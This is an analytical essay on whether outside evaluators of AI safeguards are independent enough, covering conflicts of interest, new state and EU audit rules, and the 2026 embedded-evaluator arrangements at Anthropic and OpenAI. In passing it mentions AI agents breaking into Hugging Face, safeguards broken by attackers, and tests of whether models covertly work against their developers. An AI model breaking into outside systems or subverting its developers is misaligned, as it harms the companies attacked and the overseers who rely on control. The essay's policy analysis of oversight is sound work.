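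Testers who are brought in late and for only a short time can miss a great deal. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in total after later visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

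Employees can also point testers to things they would not have thought to look for. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says, "They help you find your blind spots" (Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026, a repost of an NPR report).

These are good arguments for access, but an evaluator can have access without designing anything. Financial auditors, for example, see a client's books and interview its staff but don't write its accounting software. The argument for letting testers build safeguards has to rest on their knowledge of how defences fail and on the speed of having one team do both jobs. There may also be a political reason, since a company has more to gain from admitting outsiders who will help it than those who will only evaluate it.

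### The case for separation

OpenAI describes outside assessors as protection against "self-confirmation". An assessor who helped design the safeguard provides less of that protection, even if everyone is honest. To report that the safeguard failed, the assessor must also report that their own advice failed, which may embarrass them and make the next developer less likely to ask for their advice.

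Shared blind spots are a problem even for someone with no such worries. Suppose a team overlooks 20% of the kinds of weakness a safeguard might have. If the same team then tests the safeguard and has learned nothing in the meantime, it will overlook the same 20%. An equally good team whose oversights had nothing to do with the first team's would leave only 4%. In general, if each team overlooks a share $p$ of the weaknesses, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their oversights, the share that both miss is

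$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If each team misses a share $p = 0.2$ of flaws and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss the same 12%. Two teams that trained together and read the same papers might well have misses this correlated, and in a field this small it is hard to find teams without that shared background.

The same calculation shows how good a fresh team has to be. A less skilled team that overlooks 60% of weaknesses, independently of the builders, also leaves 12% unfound, compared with 20% for builders who learn nothing between designing and testing. But if the builders take a serious second look and find half of what they missed, they leave only 10%, which is better than the less skilled team. Google DeepMind's tests of its own Gemini defences suggest that a skilled team can take such a look, though the builders of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke mostly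 didn't.

Evaluators may also depend on money from the companies they evaluate. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An evaluator who also consults for a client, as Arthur Andersen did, could lose two streams of income by annoying that client.

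Working closely with a company can also limit what a tester may publish. A tester inside the company learns secrets that the company will reasonably want to protect. But a person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that outsiders may need the same information to judge a model's risk. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* also describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

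Employees may be afraid to talk to evaluators too. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. If Balesni is right, an evaluator could work inside the company and still learn little from its employees.

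### What the laws require

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, as CSET explains. Its Appendix 3.5 requires companies that sign the code to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models, with two exceptions. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, one exception is for a model that the company can show to be "similarly safe" to another that already complies, and the other is for a company that can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

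The final version kept the requirement despite talk of dropping it, as Technology's Legal Edge notes. The second exception is a reasonable response to the shortage of evaluators, but it also gives companies a reason not to look hard for one. The think tank interface had proposed allowing this exception only after a four-week search, and wanted the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators for competence and independence. Accreditation would help new evaluators enter the market, which would make strict independence rules more practical.

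Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that large developers must retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, and the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* also lists "annual independent third-party audits". California and New York already had safety laws for such developers, but neither state required these yearly audits. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

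Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Act as a move from relying on developers' own documents to verifying them. But auditing compliance is different from attacking a safeguard. A developer could follow its published safety framework and still have a filter that an expert can beat in an afternoon. The Act also increases demand for evaluators, and developers will hire and pay them, as companies do with financial auditors. Some of those best qualified to audit a framework may have advised on writing it.

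California's AB 1405 covers conflicts of interest in more detail. It creates a public registry of AI auditors, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026 along with SB 813, which sets out how verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law (CIO Dive). According to the official digest from June, before the bill passed (reproduced by CalMatters), it would bar an auditor from a covered audit if the auditor had any interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. It would also bar auditors from negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. A violation could lead to removal from the registry and referral to the state's attorney general.

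The digest's wording is broad enough to exclude someone who had designed the safeguard under audit. But someone would have to decide in each case whether earlier advice was enough to impair an auditor's judgement, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley lists the forbidden services. The rule may also apply to few audits at first. The 2025 version of the bill covered only audits that a state statute required, according to the California Assembly's analysis, and California doesn't yet require frontier developers to have an annual audit like the one in Illinois.

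Both sides at a hearing on the bill compared AI auditing with accounting. The head of the Transparency Coalition, a supporter of the bill, said that businesses wouldn't work without audited financial statements. The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards and, according to Citizen Portal, warned that a registry without them would "breed distrust". The Chamber has a point about standards, but it is a better argument for writing them than for letting developers choose auditors without conflict-of-interest rules. Those rules don't depend on agreement about how to test a model.

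### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators will have "access comparable to an employee's", so they can watch models in training, talk to staff, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

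Later that month, both companies signed the White House accord, which includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledges and the accord are voluntary.

More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on 18 September about what independence should mean for evaluators. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's three minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, who "should not have other significant commercial business with them" and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. None of these conditions prevents evaluators from reviewing their own work. An evaluator could help design a safeguard without pay, judge it a year later, and still meet all three.

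Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator appears to fail one of these independence rules. On the day of the letter, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would fill the role through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. But as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly for now, and says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though critics have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

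The promise on publication also became weaker in practice. Two people told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions. It says it lets evaluators it has worked with before reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. Reserving that right is hard to reconcile with Amodei's words. OpenAI says it doesn't seek approval over whole reports, redacts only confidential material, and lets evaluators disclose major redactions.

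OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors have different tasks and different limits.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
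| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |

The four firms have substantial access, but far less than an employee has. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list, which includes source code, training data and monitoring systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that in many cases OpenAI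 also approves the members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo's task raises the most interesting question about self-review. One of the claims it will assess is that training did not give OpenAI's models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. If OpenAI used its 2025 work with Apollo to train its current models, Apollo will be judging something it helped to make. But Apollo knows the subject better than almost anyone, so excluding it would be a loss. It would be better to keep Apollo and have someone else test whatever parts of the training came from the joint project.

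OpenAI's researchers will use Goodfire's findings to improve their models, and Goodfire will use its own software to help debug them. That sounds more like helping to build the models than auditing them. The work may be very useful, but calling Goodfire an independent assessor makes it harder for outsiders to tell which of the four reports to treat as audits.

### Arrangements that separate building from judging

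A developer can have the testers who helped design a safeguard keep attacking it while engineers improve it, then bring in a team that wasn't involved to run the final test. The new team should probably make its first attempts before reading the earlier testers' notes, so that it doesn't start with their assumptions. It can then use the notes to avoid repeating work.

The evidence for using a fresh team for the final test is only suggestive. The retest by Nasr and colleagues supports it, but they also had more computing power than the designers and were very experienced attackers. To show how much of the difference comes from independence, an experiment would have to give the same safeguard to builders and outsiders with equal skill and time. The developer also has to give testers a working copy of the final version, which AISI didn't get for GPT-5.5.

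There is better evidence for withholding tests from the builders, since both Chen and colleagues and Shi and colleagues found that scores on familiar tests exaggerated the improvement. A withheld test can also work within one organisation, as long as its writers don't share it with the builders. But it doesn't fully solve the self-review problem. If the same person writes the training tasks and the withheld test, both will reflect that person's idea of what deception looks like. Apollo and OpenAI reduced this risk by giving the two jobs to different researchers.

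Disclosing an evaluator's earlier involvement takes little effort, and OpenAI's protocols for its four assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A useful disclosure would name the parts of the safeguard that the evaluator worked on. A general statement that the evaluator has collaborated with the developer before is true of nearly everyone in the field, so it gives readers almost no information. Disclosure lets readers discount a result, but it doesn't make the test any harder, so it works best alongside the other arrangements.

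Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, requires it to accept redactions of confidential information, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", and allows it to explain how they affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms give readers some warning when a report leaves out something important, though an evaluator may not know about information the developer never showed it.

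The easiest rule to agree on is that evaluators' pay shouldn't depend on their findings. Stan Ventures reports that OpenAI already says it never ties assessors' payments to positive findings. But an evaluator paid a fixed fee may still hope to be hired again. Suppose a developer renews a $1 million contract 90% of the time after a favourable report and 60% of the time after a harsh one. The harsh report then costs the evaluator an average of $300,000 in future revenue, even though the fee for writing it was the same.

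Paying evaluators from a common fund, and not letting developers choose them, would remove most of that incentive. The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had someone else repeat a sample of their measurements. The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

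The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much the payment alone mattered. Smoke from a chimney is also easier to re-measure than a safeguard's resistance to jailbreaks, because the result of a jailbreak test depends on the tester's skill. But a second team could retest a random sample of safeguards that evaluators had passed. If it kept breaking the ones that a particular evaluator had approved, developers and regulators would have reason to doubt that evaluator's approvals, whether the cause was a conflict of interest or a lack of skill.
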